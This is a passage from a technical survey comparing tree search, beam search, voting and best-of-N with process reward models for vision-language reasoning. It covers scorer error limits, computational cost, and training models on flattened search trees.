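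Trained scorers also need to pick better answers than voting, which chooses the most common answer among the sampled solutions. Qiao and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with 16 solutions per problem from InternVL3-8B. Average accuracy was 51.8% for a single solution, 54.3% for voting, 55.0% for an ordinary process reward model, and 56.5% for BayesianPRM. The ordinary model did worse than voting on two of the four benchmarks. VisualPRM's lead over voting was larger, at 2.4 points with 8 solutions and 3.1 with 128. The VisualPRM team also trained a scorer only on final answers, and it picked worse from 128 solutions than from 64. The calculation above would predict this drop if convincing errors are common enough.

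The Qwen-VL-PRM paper compares three uses of one scorer: choosing each next step during a search, averaging the step scores of finished solutions, and rating each finished solution in one pass. Choosing step by step was the weakest, and on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic puzzles with pictures, it sometimes did worse than no search. Rating whole solutions in one pass worked best, beating step-by-step choice by 4 to 9 points on the two puzzle sets with Qwen models, even though the scorer was trained on single steps. A finished solution contains evidence about its early steps that was not available when the search had to choose them. The step-by-step search kept only one partial solution at a time, though, so a beam search that kept several might have narrowed the gap.

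### What an imperfect scorer rules out

Work on text and code has gone further in establishing the limits. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses a scorer that accepts or rejects whole candidates. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, $\tau$ the chance that the scorer accepts a right one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the program returns a random accepted candidate, its success rate can't exceed the share of accepted candidates that are right, however many it samples:

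$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the ceiling is 66% on questions the model gets right 30% of the time, but only 19% on questions it gets right 5% of the time. The same scorer is therefore much less useful on hard questions. An executor that checks finished maze routes never accepts a wrong one, so $f = 0$ and the ceiling is 100%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a ceiling on the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach in programming, where the scorer is a set of tests that some faulty programs pass. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed. If, for example, 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can't match a strong model that is correct 85% of the time on its first try, however many attempts it gets. When they added a penalty for each faulty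 program returned, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit for every selection rule that works from a model's samples, their probabilities and an imperfect scorer. In the worst case, the result falls short of the ideal by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error. $C$ measures how rarely the model produces the answers it should: if it is right once in 16 tries and the ideal is to return only right answers, $C$ is 16. With a typical scoring error of 0.1, the guaranteed shortfall is then 0.1 on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. At once in 100 tries, it is 0.25.

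Best-of-N can come close to this limit with a well-chosen $N$, but too many samples make it worse. The proposed alternative restricts how strongly the scores can override the model's own probabilities, and its accuracy does not fall as $N$ grows. In tests of language models on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while that of the alternative stayed steady.

Tree search applies the scorer at every depth, so its errors can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where all strings without *c* are equally good. The scorer overrates each partial string that ends in *a* by 10%. A program that samples letters according to these scores should choose *a* and *b* equally often, but it chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, this raises the average number of *a*s from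 200 to about 210, or about one standard deviation. The overall distortion grows with the square root of the length.

In another example, the score reflects a step only after the next one has been taken. Such a scorer can't help choose the current step, but it can show that the previous one was bad. A program can use that information only if it can backtrack.

### A misreading that every branch shares

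When all the branches share a misreading of the image, a scorer similar to the model that generated them may approve them all. Wang, Guan and colleagues show VisualPRM rewarding a step that relies on a "cylindrical hole" that isn't in the figure. Visual misinterpretation is the most common cause of wrong steps in VisualProcessBench.

The best remedy so far is to check claims about the image separately from the reasoning. For EVPV-PRM, the policy model lists the visual fact behind each step, such as "the radius is 2". A second model, which doesn't see the solution, extracts lengths, angles and relations from the image once per question. A program matches the two lists and computes a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1, which drops sharply if even one claim has no support. The score of each step that depends on the image then becomes

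$$R = \sigma(\beta(r - \tau))\,R_{\text{base}}$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ runs from −1 to 1, $\sigma$ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is here the reliability at its midpoint, and $\beta$ sets how sharp it is. An unsupported reading therefore pushes the score towards neutral.

The extracted facts may matter more than this formula. Giving Qwen3-VL-235B both the facts and the formula raised its macro-F1 from 58.5 to 65.5. The switch never changes a score from positive to negative, so with a cut-off at zero it can't change a verdict, and the gain must come from the facts. The switch can still change which solution ranks first. The policy model can still leave a claim off its list, and the second model can misread the image the same way the policy model does.

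*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a scorer, Perceval, to check each claim about the image against the image and repair the response. The program cuts the response where a false claim begins and has the model rewrite the rest, several times if necessary. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) addresses perception errors during training by passing the model's description of the image to a reasoner that doesn't have the image. If the reasoner can't solve the problem from the description, the perception was at fault, and the model gets a lower reward for it.

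### A correct line that looks wrong early on

The right route through a maze may first lead away from the exit. A scorer that favours progress towards the exit will give those early steps a low score, and a beam search may then discard the route permanently.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* measured how often search discards promising lines of reasoning in text-only mathematics. With 7-billion-parameter models and beams of eight lines, 77% to 89% of failed searches had dropped every line that could still have succeeded. When each method produced one finished line, scorer-guided search found a correct solution more often than plain sampling. With 32 lines, plain sampling succeeded more often, by about 20 to 30 points on competition problems and by more on the hardest ones.

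Making the selection partly random helped. The program drew lines with probabilities based on their scores, and a temperature setting controlled how much the scores counted. On the hardest problems, the largest gain came at a temperature of 10, where the share of selection rounds that kept a usable line rose by 11.2 points. If scores range from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring line at that temperature is only about 10% more likely to be kept than the lowest-scoring one, so choosing almost at random worked better than relying on the scores. Continuing each line once and scoring the result gained at most 6 points.

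Two remedies for wrong scores have been tested on images. Hu and colleagues use a wide beam early in the search, and LLaVA-CoT returns to an earlier stage. Rohatgi and colleagues support going back with theory. Their algorithm, VGB, randomly adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, its accuracy does not get worse as the text gets longer.

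### A persuasive wrong drawing

In the chord problem, if the circle's centre is at (0, 0) and the chord runs from (−4, 3) to (4, 3), the perpendicular from the centre meets the chord at (0, 3). If the model's code draws it to (0.5, 3) instead, the line looks correct but is 3.04 long rather than 3. A scorer that evaluates the image will probably approve it, and later steps may use the false right angle.

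A program can catch this error from the coordinates. If two lines are perpendicular, the product of their horizontal components and the product of their vertical components add up to zero. Here the sum is 0.5 × 8 + 3 × 0 = 4, so the program can reject the drawing before any model rates it. *T1* (2025), which studies small text models, proves for a simple case that best-of-N improves when a tool makes the scorer better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the earlier calculation, the tool removes convincing errors, which helps far more than removing plain ones.

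A generated image has no coordinates to check. Among ways to score one, comparing several drawings has the best evidence behind it, as Lu and colleagues did with rough maze sketches. The comparison fails if the generator keeps making the same mistake.

### Branches that are nearly the same

The calculation above assumed independent candidates. Suppose instead that a model always takes the right step on 40% of questions and always takes the same wrong step on the others. Five candidates then include a right one 40% of the time, compared with 92% if they were independent. Duplicates also crowd out alternatives. A beam of four may hold four wordings of the same mistake, all with high scores.

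Raising the temperature produces more varied wording, but not necessarily different ideas. Asking for several different steps in one reply, as Yao and colleagues did, is a more direct way to get different ideas. If there is an executor, the program can also merge branches that lead to the same state, such as two orders of placing the same tiles, and use the freed places for new branches. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also considers drawing candidates from several models, which helps most when the models fail on different questions.

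## Cost, and comparison at equal computation

Wider beams, repeated checks and a second scorer all use computation that could instead be used to sample more chains of thought. A fair comparison is therefore between tree search and a vote over as many chains as the same amount of computation could generate.

### Units of cost

A model call is one request to a model. The reply may be a page of reasoning or a single "Yes", so two methods that make the same number of calls can differ widely in computation. Counting tokens is more precise, but a written token takes longer than a read one, because a model reads its input tokens together and writes its output one token at a time. Image tokens add to the input, and according to *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026), they increase the computation before the reply begins and for each word of it, as well as memory use and total delay. A search through imagined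 viewpoints also has to render them, and rendering took up most of MindJourney's running time.

In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues propose a standard way to report cost, with waiting time listed separately:

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}\,T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{scorer}}\,T_{\text{scorer}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

Here $P$ is a model's number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the computation used by outside checks, such as running code. A policy model with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, and a scorer with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion. A search that renders views would need another term for the world model.

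Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Independent chains can all run at once, while beam search must score the candidates at each step before extending them, and MCTS must finish one iteration before starting the next.

Programs can also store the intermediate results for tokens that a model has already processed. All branches on a question begin with the same text and image, so the model needs to process these only once. The saving is larger when the steps add pictures. In a chain of ten visual steps, the first call processes one picture, the second processes two, and the tenth processes ten, for a total of 55. With stored results, the model processes each of the ten pictures once. At OpenAI's figure of 1,229 tokens per picture, that reduces the image tokens processed from about 67,600 to 12,300. But branches can share the stored results for a new picture only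 if they grow from the step that drew it.

### How many calls a search can make

Wang and colleagues gave VisuoThink three candidates per step and a limit of ten steps. Suppose every rollout runs to that limit. At the first step, each candidate needs one call and its rollout needs nine more, which makes 30 calls for the three. At the second step the total is 27, and at the last it is 3. The program also makes one vote per step. For width $w$ and depth $d$, the maximum is

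$$w\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2} + d = 3 \times 55 + 10 = 175$$

One chain with the same tools makes at most 10 calls, so about 17 such chains and a vote would use as many calls as a full search. The ratio is smaller for short problems: if every line ends after four steps, the search makes 34 calls and the chain makes 4. Widening the tree to seven candidates raises the search's maximum to 395 calls. The 20-step chains that beat the search on the level-4 maps make at most 20 calls each.

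In VReST, each iteration can generate five candidate steps at each of up to eight levels. Each candidate takes three model calls, one to write the step and two to rate it, so ten iterations make at most 10 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 calls. The actual number is usually lower, because many reasoning paths reach an answer before the eighth level and later iterations can start partway down the tree.

Lin and colleagues ran MCTS for up to 30 iterations. Each iteration uses one call to write a step and five to check it, so 30 iterations take 180 calls. The table compares these maximums. The last column counts the rounds of calls that must run one after another, even with unlimited hardware.

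| Method | Calls | Steps written | Checks or votes | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisuoThink, one chain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| VisuoThink with search | 175 | 165 | 10 | 65 |
| VReST | 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 160 |
| Lin, best-of-N on a five-step problem | 50 | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Lin, beam search on a five-step problem | 408 | 68 | 340 | 10 |
| Lin, MCTS | 180 | 30 | 150 | 60 |

How the methods rank by computation depends on the unit used to measure it. In Lin and colleagues' study, beam search makes more than twice as many calls as MCTS but could finish in a sixth of the rounds. MCTS writes only slightly more steps than best-of-N, and nearly all its extra computation goes to checking them. Wei and colleagues report that methods tend to do well when about 20% to 30% of the computation goes to evaluation. Checks make up two thirds of the calls in VReST and five sixths in Lin and colleagues'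 MCTS, although a check may be much shorter than a step.

VisuoThink's search also produces up to 165 new pictures, compared with ten for a single chain. At 1,229 tokens per picture, 165 pictures add up to about 200,000 image tokens.

### What the clock shows

Zhang and colleagues measured the average time per question for VReST and its rivals, in seconds:

| Method | MathVista | MathVision | CharXiv |
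|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| One chain | 7.3 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Vote over ten chains | 15.3 | 24.2 | 19.4 |
| Best-of-N with ten chains | 18.6 | 28.5 | 21.1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 34.4 | 45.9 | 39.3 |
| VReST | 108.9 | 157.7 | 127.6 |

Sampling ten chains of thought and taking a vote took only about twice as long as generating one chain. VReST took about 15 times as long as one chain and seven times as long as the vote. That ratio is much smaller than would be expected from the maximum number of calls, partly because two thirds of the calls only need the probability of a "Yes".

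On MathVista, VReST took as long as seven runs of the ten-chain vote, or 70 chains. Measured by steps written, VReST's maximum of 400 equals 50 chains of eight steps. Voting over 50 or 70 chains might still not have matched VReST, because extra chains add little once the most common answer is stable. But VReST used far more computation than the ten-chain vote when it led by 3 to 7 points on the three sets.

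Zhang and colleagues also plotted accuracy for four methods on a shared horizontal axis, which shows the number of chains for voting and best-of-N, the width of the tree for Tree of Thoughts, and the number of iterations for VReST. VReST with voting is the most accurate at every point, which they take as evidence that it makes better use of additional computation. But at ten on the axis, voting generates at most 80 steps, assuming chains of up to eight steps, while VReST may generate 400 steps and run 800 checks.

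The amount of computation per iteration also varies between methods. One iteration of VReST generates up to 40 steps, while one iteration of Lin and colleagues' MCTS generates a single step. Thirty iterations of Lin and colleagues' search generate about as much text as six five-step chains, so plotting iterations and chains on the same axis would make that search look less efficient than it is.

### A beam search against a vote

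*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026), a competition entry, reports the most direct test. It compares beam search with self-consistency on EXAMS-V, a set of multiple-choice school exam questions. Each question is an image containing the text and any figures. The validation set has 4,651 questions in eleven languages. The competition allowed open models with up to 7 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

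For self-consistency, Qwen3.5-4B wrote eight chains of up to 2,048 tokens. For beam search, it first wrote two descriptions of the image. It then reasoned from each description without the image, using a beam that started at four lines and ran for up to six steps. Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, which still had access to the image, scored every step.

Beam search scored 80.74% and the vote 81.13%. Beam search correctly answered 233 questions that the vote got wrong, but missed 250 that the vote got right, a net loss of 17. Judging by these figures, the comparison seems to have covered about 4,360 of the 4,651 questions. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance more than 40% of the time, so their accuracy is best treated as a tie.

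Baxevanakis and Yang report that beam search cost 8.7 times as much as the vote, but they don't name the unit. Their call counts differ much less, at about 13 for beam search and 8 for the vote, probably because they count a whole round of beam search as one call. In an earlier trial on 200 questions with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, beam search took 42.3 seconds per question and the vote took 7.4, a ratio of 5.7.

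### Why the tree gained nothing

The scorer gave nearly everything a high mark, averaging 0.96 for descriptions and 0.85 for reasoning steps on a scale from 0 to 1, which left little room to rank one branch above another. The branches also resembled each other. On 71.9% of the questions, all the surviving branches ended in the same answer, so the search spent computation on several branches but had only one answer to choose from.

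Beam search did worse than the vote on easy questions, where at least seven of the eight sampled chains agreed and the vote was right 91.8% of the time. It corrected 48 answers on these questions and made 119 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 71. On all the others it corrected 185 and made 131 wrong, a net gain of 54. But 37 of those 185 corrections were on questions where none of the eight chains had produced a readable answer. Having the model add a single answer letter to its unfinished reasoning would have recovered some of these 37 with much less computation.

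A program that searched only when the chains disagreed might therefore score slightly higher. It would also save most of the computation, since at least seven chains agreed on about three quarters of the questions. This calculation uses the known results, so it would need to be tested on new questions.

Removing the image makes the experiment a poor test of branching alone. If a description leaves out a detail, no later step can recover it, and the scorer can only reject the lines of reasoning that lack it. In the 200-question trial, voting over two chains from each of two descriptions scored 55.0%, beam search from two descriptions scored 60.5%, and ordinary voting with access to the image scored 65.5%. Reasoning from descriptions may have lowered accuracy more than the search raised it, but with margins of error of about 7 points, the trial is too small to tell.

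Several simpler changes affected accuracy much more than the choice between a tree and a vote:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B instead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +11.4 |
| Limit of 2,048 tokens per chain instead of 1,024 | +3.7 |
| 16 chains instead of 8 | +0.15 |
| Process reward model decides when the vote is weak | −0.09 |
| Beam search instead of a vote | −0.39 |

The newer model is also the smaller of the two. The higher token limit helped, by 17.3 points in English, because many chains had been cut off before giving an answer. All eight chains were unreadable on 18.4% of the questions with the lower limit and on 2.7% with the higher one. Comparing a search with chains that run out of tokens would therefore attribute to the search a gain that a higher limit provides with little extra computation.

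Both models come from the Qwen family, and models that write shorter reasoning might gain less from a higher limit.

### When beam search won

Hu and colleagues reported the opposite ranking for PRM-BAS, their beam search for mathematical, chart and science questions. They chose its settings to match the token use of best-of-N with eight chains. The search starts with 12 lines of reasoning and drops one after every 30-token segment until two remain. For an answer of nine segments, it generates 12 + 11 + ... + 4 = 72 segments, as many as eight complete chains.

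On four benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 53.8% with a single chain, 61.5% with best-of-N and 62.4% with beam search. Best-of-N therefore achieved about 90% of beam search's gain over a single chain. On MathVista, best-of-N scored slightly higher than beam search (67.4% against 67.2%). Beam search had its largest lead, 2.5 points, on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts.

Beam search's advantage over best-of-N depended on the scorer. When Hu and colleagues trained the scorer only on finished answers, without labels for intermediate steps, beam search averaged 58.1% and best-of-N 59.8%. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of generated tokens also leaves out the computation used for scoring. In the nine-segment example, beam search needs 72 scores, while best-of-N needs as few as eight.

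The two studies differ in nearly every part of the method:

| | Hu and colleagues | Baxevanakis and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Image during reasoning | In context | Removed after the description |
| Scorer's training data | Mostly free-form questions, with steps by the policy model and a close relative | Solutions by GPT-4.1 |
| Starting beam | 12 lines | 4 lines |
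| Rival | Best-of-N with the same scorer | Majority vote |
| Beam search minus rival | +0.9 | −0.39 |

The scorer is the most likely reason for the different results. When Hu and colleagues trained their scorer on data from Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, the average for Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 62.3% to 61.1%, so even a change within one model family had an effect. InternVL2-8B, which is from another family, had a smaller gain of 3.0 points over a single chain. Baxevanakis and Yang used a scorer trained on another model's solutions and applied it to questions that often depend on school subjects outside mathematics.

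Baxevanakis and Yang say that they adopted the search settings of PRM-BAS, but their beam started a third as wide and narrowed by a different rule. They also compared beam search with a different baseline, a majority vote. Hu and colleagues did not test a majority vote in PRM-BAS, so it might have matched their beam search as well.

The image never changes in either study, so neither result shows how a tree of visual steps would compare with a vote over chains with visual steps using equal computation. The outcome could differ on a maze, where an executor provides scores that do not saturate.

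### Cheaper trees

A narrowing beam saves more computation as the answer gets longer. With Hu and colleagues' settings, an answer of nine segments requires generating 72 segments, a third fewer than with a beam that stays at 12 lines. An answer of 20 segments requires generating 95 instead of 240, a saving of 60%.

*Chopping Trees* (2025) merges branches during the search when they express the same idea in different words. On text-only problems, including GSM8K, this reduced the number of explored nodes by 85% to 90% and made the search up to 2.3 times as fast as other tree searches. Accuracy was typically within 5% of the strongest baseline. A loss close to 5% would erase the advantage that beam search had over best-of-N in Hu and colleagues' study.

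Scoring less often saves time too. In another 200-question trial, Baxevanakis and Yang used the process reward model to choose among finished chains. Scoring every step took 56.3 seconds per question and did not improve on the vote's 63.0%. Scoring each chain once took 6.0 seconds and reached 66.0%, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. They also skipped the scorer whenever at least five of eight chains agreed.

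Batching and shared prefixes help sampled chains at least as much as trees. When Baxevanakis and Yang used both and doubled the number of chains from 8 to 16, the time per question rose by only about a quarter, from 11.8 to 14.6 seconds. They did not measure how much of the saving came from each technique.

Using fewer image tokens reduces the computation each call needs. *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) reports that when LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image tokens were cut from 2,880 to 640, four existing pruning methods kept between 95.6% and 98.2% of the model's performance, averaged over ten general benchmarks. *How Much Can We Prune?* used a slow search to find better sets of tokens than current methods select, so there is still room for improvement.

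These averages may not carry over to mazes and diagrams, where a thin line can decide the answer. Even on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph, one of the four pruning methods lowered the score from 86.8 to 79.5. Pruning could save the most computation in a search over visual steps, since each branch adds new images, but if it removed a maze wall from one image, it would mislead every branch that grows from that image. *AVIS* (2026) adjusts both how many image tokens to keep and how much reasoning to sample for each question.

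Shortening single chains makes it harder for tree search to outperform chain-of-thought prompting at equal computation. *ESTAR* (2026) trains models to stop once further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. On four sets of reasoning problems, this cut the average chain from 4,799 tokens to 1,290 with almost no loss of accuracy. A model could then generate three chains and take a vote among their answers, using fewer tokens than one chain used before.

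## Search carried out inside a single chain

Developers can also train a model to search within a single chain of thought. The model generates an attempt, and if it detects an error, it tries a different approach. If this works as well as an external tree search, it eliminates the separate search program and scorer, along with most of the extra computation.

In tree search, the program gives the model only the steps on the current branch, while in a single chain every abandoned attempt stays in the context. In the four-by-four maze, tree search would drop the failed third move, "right", while a chain might read "right, right, right, no, there is a wall, down". Keeping the failed move may help here, because the context then includes a note about the wall. It can also mislead the model, which may be why revision did worse than tree search in the Game of 24.

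In a single chain, the model also has to decide when to go back. Suppose each move is right with probability $p$, the model notices a wrong move with probability $d$ and tries again, and it never abandons a right one. Each move then ends up right with probability

$$\frac{p}{1 - (1-p)\,d}$$

At $p = 0.95$, a 20-move route succeeds 36% of the time if the model detects none of its mistakes, 59% if it detects half, and 90% if it detects nine in ten.

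Vision-language models of early 2025 hardly ever backtracked in their reasoning. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to count instances of backtracking in answers to 300 spatial questions. The average was 0.00 per question for both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The average was still 0.00 after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The team therefore trained its model on examples of backtracking taken from search trees.

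### Turning a tree into training text

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Mulberry*, had already trained vision-language models on the results of a tree search. Sarch and colleagues followed with a model called ViGoRL, and two studies from 2026 build on their recipe: *Thinking with Blueprints* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026). In *Faithful GRPO*, the recipe works as follows:

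1. A large teacher model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, runs MCTS on a training question with a known answer. It writes three next steps from a node and plays each one forward twice to an answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and passes a 1 or a 0 back up the tree.
3. After the search, the program flattens some of the paths into plain text. A direct chain goes straight to the right answer. A corrected chain follows a wrong branch, continues with "Wait, this seems off. Let's try something else.", and then follows the right branch.
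4. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B learns to imitate these texts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.
5. In reinforcement learning, the smaller model answers further questions, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

The search chooses nodes with a relative of the UCT rule, known as PUCT:

$$\text{PUCT}(v) = Q(v) + c\,P(v)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u N(u)}}{1 + N(v)}$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the estimated value of child $v$, $N(v)$ is its number of visits, and the sum runs over $v$ and its siblings. $P(v)$ is a prior probability, so the search tries likely steps sooner. Kancheti and colleagues set $c = 2$ and ran eight simulations, which allows at most 48 rollouts per question. They kept about ten of the shortest chains for each question, eight direct and two corrected.

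The program can check against the known answer, so this search doesn't need a learned scorer. But a lucky guess can pass the check, as it can with rollout labels for scorers.

In the corrected chains, the program inserts the "Wait" sentence because the branch is known to have failed, but the text may not contain anything that would have revealed the mistake. A model can therefore learn the wording without learning when to use it. In Mulberry, the training objective also covers the wrong step, so the model is trained to make the mistake as well as correct it.

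| | Mulberry | ViGoRL | Thinking with Blueprints | Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Four models together | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Questions searched | 260,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Training texts | About 260,000, with 15,000 used for learning corrections | 30,000 | 65,000 | 45,000 |
| A step contains | Text | Text and a point in the image | An object, an analysis or the answer | Text and a box in the image |
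| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How much the tree adds

Only one of these studies reports a direct test of whether the training texts need to come from a tree. Sarch and colleagues trained a second version of ViGoRL on successful chains that the same teacher had written without search. On the validation questions of SAT, which also supplied the training questions, this version scored 63.3% and the tree-trained version 62.9%. On BLINK, which was not in the training data, the tree-trained version scored 48.5% and the other 46.2%. Each BLINK score has a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the evidence that tree search gives an advantage is weak.

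Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on answers alone, without any reasoning, achieved most of ViGoRL's gain on SAT. It raised the model's score from 46.1% to 58.3%, or 12 of the 17 points that ViGoRL gained.

The training did change how the model reasons. ViGoRL backtracked 0.47 times per question and looked at 3.5 regions of the image, compared with 1.4 regions for the untrained model. But removing the coordinates from the training texts while keeping the search reduced backtracking to 0.02 times per question, so corrected chains in the training data are evidently not enough to make a model backtrack.

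Huang and colleagues tested the corrected mistakes separately and found that adding them raised Mulberry's accuracy on MathVista from 50.9% to 51.7%. The original model scored 43.0%, so most of the improvement came from the paths without corrections.

They also tested the search itself on 1,000 geometry problems with diagrams. GPT-4o solved 58.2% without search, and MCTS with GPT-4o alone found a correct path for 63.8%. When three other models also proposed and rated steps, the search found one for 80.2%. One model's branches tend to repeat the same ideas, so adding other models helped more here than further search. The program had the true answers, so these rates are higher than a search could reach on a question whose answer is unknown.

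### Thinking with Blueprints

In *Thinking with Blueprints*, the model first lists the relevant objects, with a box and a short description for each, and then reasons from this list, which Ma and colleagues call a blueprint. Each step of the teacher's search adds an object, analyses the list or gives the answer.

Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}}\,R_{\text{card}} + R_{\text{cons}}$$

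$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a right answer, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards a readable format. $R_{\text{card}}$ is the number of listed objects divided by the number the question calls for, capped at 2, so the model gains no more reward by padding the list beyond that point. $R_{\text{cons}}$ measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer. The team also made altered copies of the training questions, for example by changing "left" to "right" or removing an object from the picture, so that a memorized answer would be wrong.

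The table shows accuracy in percent. The SAT test questions appear to be the SAT-Real set on which MindJourney was tested.

| Model | SAT validation | SAT test | BLINK | RoboSpatial | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 56.8 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 66.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chain-of-thought | 52.6 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 66.3 | 82.2 |
| After fine-tuning on flattened trees | 70.1 | 68.7 | – | 53.5 | – |
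| After reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 79.7 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 58.3 | 72.7 | 56.3 | 65.4 | 84.2 |

The 36-point gain on SAT validation was measured on questions much like those in training. On the last three sets, the gain over the untrained model's direct answers is 1 to 4 points. Fine-tuning on the flattened trees alone lowered the RoboSpatial score by 13 points.

The rewards and the altered questions account for much of the improvement outside the training data. Without the two blueprint rewards, the model scored 63.6% on the SAT test, almost the same as the untrained model. Without the altered questions, it scored 68.3%. Both versions also scored below the untrained model on RoboSpatial. Ma and colleagues did not report a version that kept the rewards but used ordinary teacher chains, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the tree.

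### Faithful GRPO

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the form of reinforcement learning that ViGoRL and both 2026 systems use. As in the training of AVIC-R, it favours attempts with above-average rewards. It compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of five attempts are right and rewards are 1 or 0, the right ones get about +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82.

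This reward takes no account of whether the written reasoning supports the answer. Kancheti and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made the reasoning less consistent as accuracy rose. Their remedy adds separate values for consistency and for accurate claims about the image:

$$A_i = A_{i,\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_{i,k}$$

Each weight $\lambda_k$ grows while the batch average for that quality is below a threshold and shrinks once the average is above it. The threshold for consistency is 95%.

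| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of seven sets | MindCube | SAT-Real | Reasoning contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.2 | 35.1 | 63.1 | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 59.7 | 30.8 | 59.2 | – |
| Fine-tuned on flattened trees | 57.7 | – | – | 7.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.2 | 41.7 | 67.0 | 26.1 |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2 | 49.3 | 65.7 | 1.7 |

After training to imitate the flattened trees, the model was less accurate than the untrained model with a chain-of-thought prompt. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 3.0 points above that of the untrained model's direct answers, a baseline that many models trained to reason fail to reach. Two thirds of that gain comes from MindCube, and on three of the seven test sets the trained model still did worse than a direct answer.

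The 26% matters for the claim that a chain contains a search, because when the reasoning argues for "lamp" and the answer is "box", as in one of the paper's examples, the written attempts and corrections did not determine the answer. Faithful GRPO removes most of these contradictions, and accuracy also rises.

*Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what models write and what they use. Whenever a model wrote an object's coordinates, a program replaced them with random ones and let the model continue. On two sets of spatial questions, this changed the accuracy of four open models by less than one point.

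Coordinates helped when words could not identify a position. In a task that required following one wire among many, a model trained to write coordinates solved 69.3% of the problems, compared with 24.4% for a model trained to describe positions in words. Once the picture had labels, the model using words did better. In a grid maze, row and column numbers could serve as labels.

### One trained chain against an outside search

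Three studies in earlier sections can be roughly compared because they used Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista. Mulberry's trained version of the model scores 63.1% with one chain. A vote over ten chains from the untrained model reached 62.3%, VReST's tree search reached 65.4%, and best-of-N with eight chains and a trained scorer reached 67.4%. Training made a single chain about as accurate as a ten-chain vote, but tree search and best-of-N still scored higher. However, the studies measured different baseline scores for the untrained model, so gaps of 2 or 3 points may not be real.

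On SAT-Real, the evidence for outside search is weaker. GPT-4o scored between 68.0% and 69.3% with MindJourney. With chain-of-thought alone, Kancheti and colleagues measured 68.7% for GPT-4o, and Ma and colleagues 63.3%. Depending on which baseline is right, the search improved on chain-of-thought by between 0 and 6 points. GPT-5-Thinking and the 7-billion-parameter blueprint model, neither of which used rendered views, both scored higher than GPT-4o with MindJourney.

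### Cropping inside the chain

A trained chain can also contain visual steps. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to use images in their chain of thought. They can crop, zoom and rotate a picture as they reason, without a separate specialized model, and can combine these steps with Python code.

The company reports 95.7% on V\* Bench, far above the earlier results for GPT-4o with Visual Sketchpad and GPT-4o-mini with beam search. The models differ too much for these results to show whether a single chain works better than tree search, but adding an external tree search could raise the 95.7% score by only 4.3 points at most.

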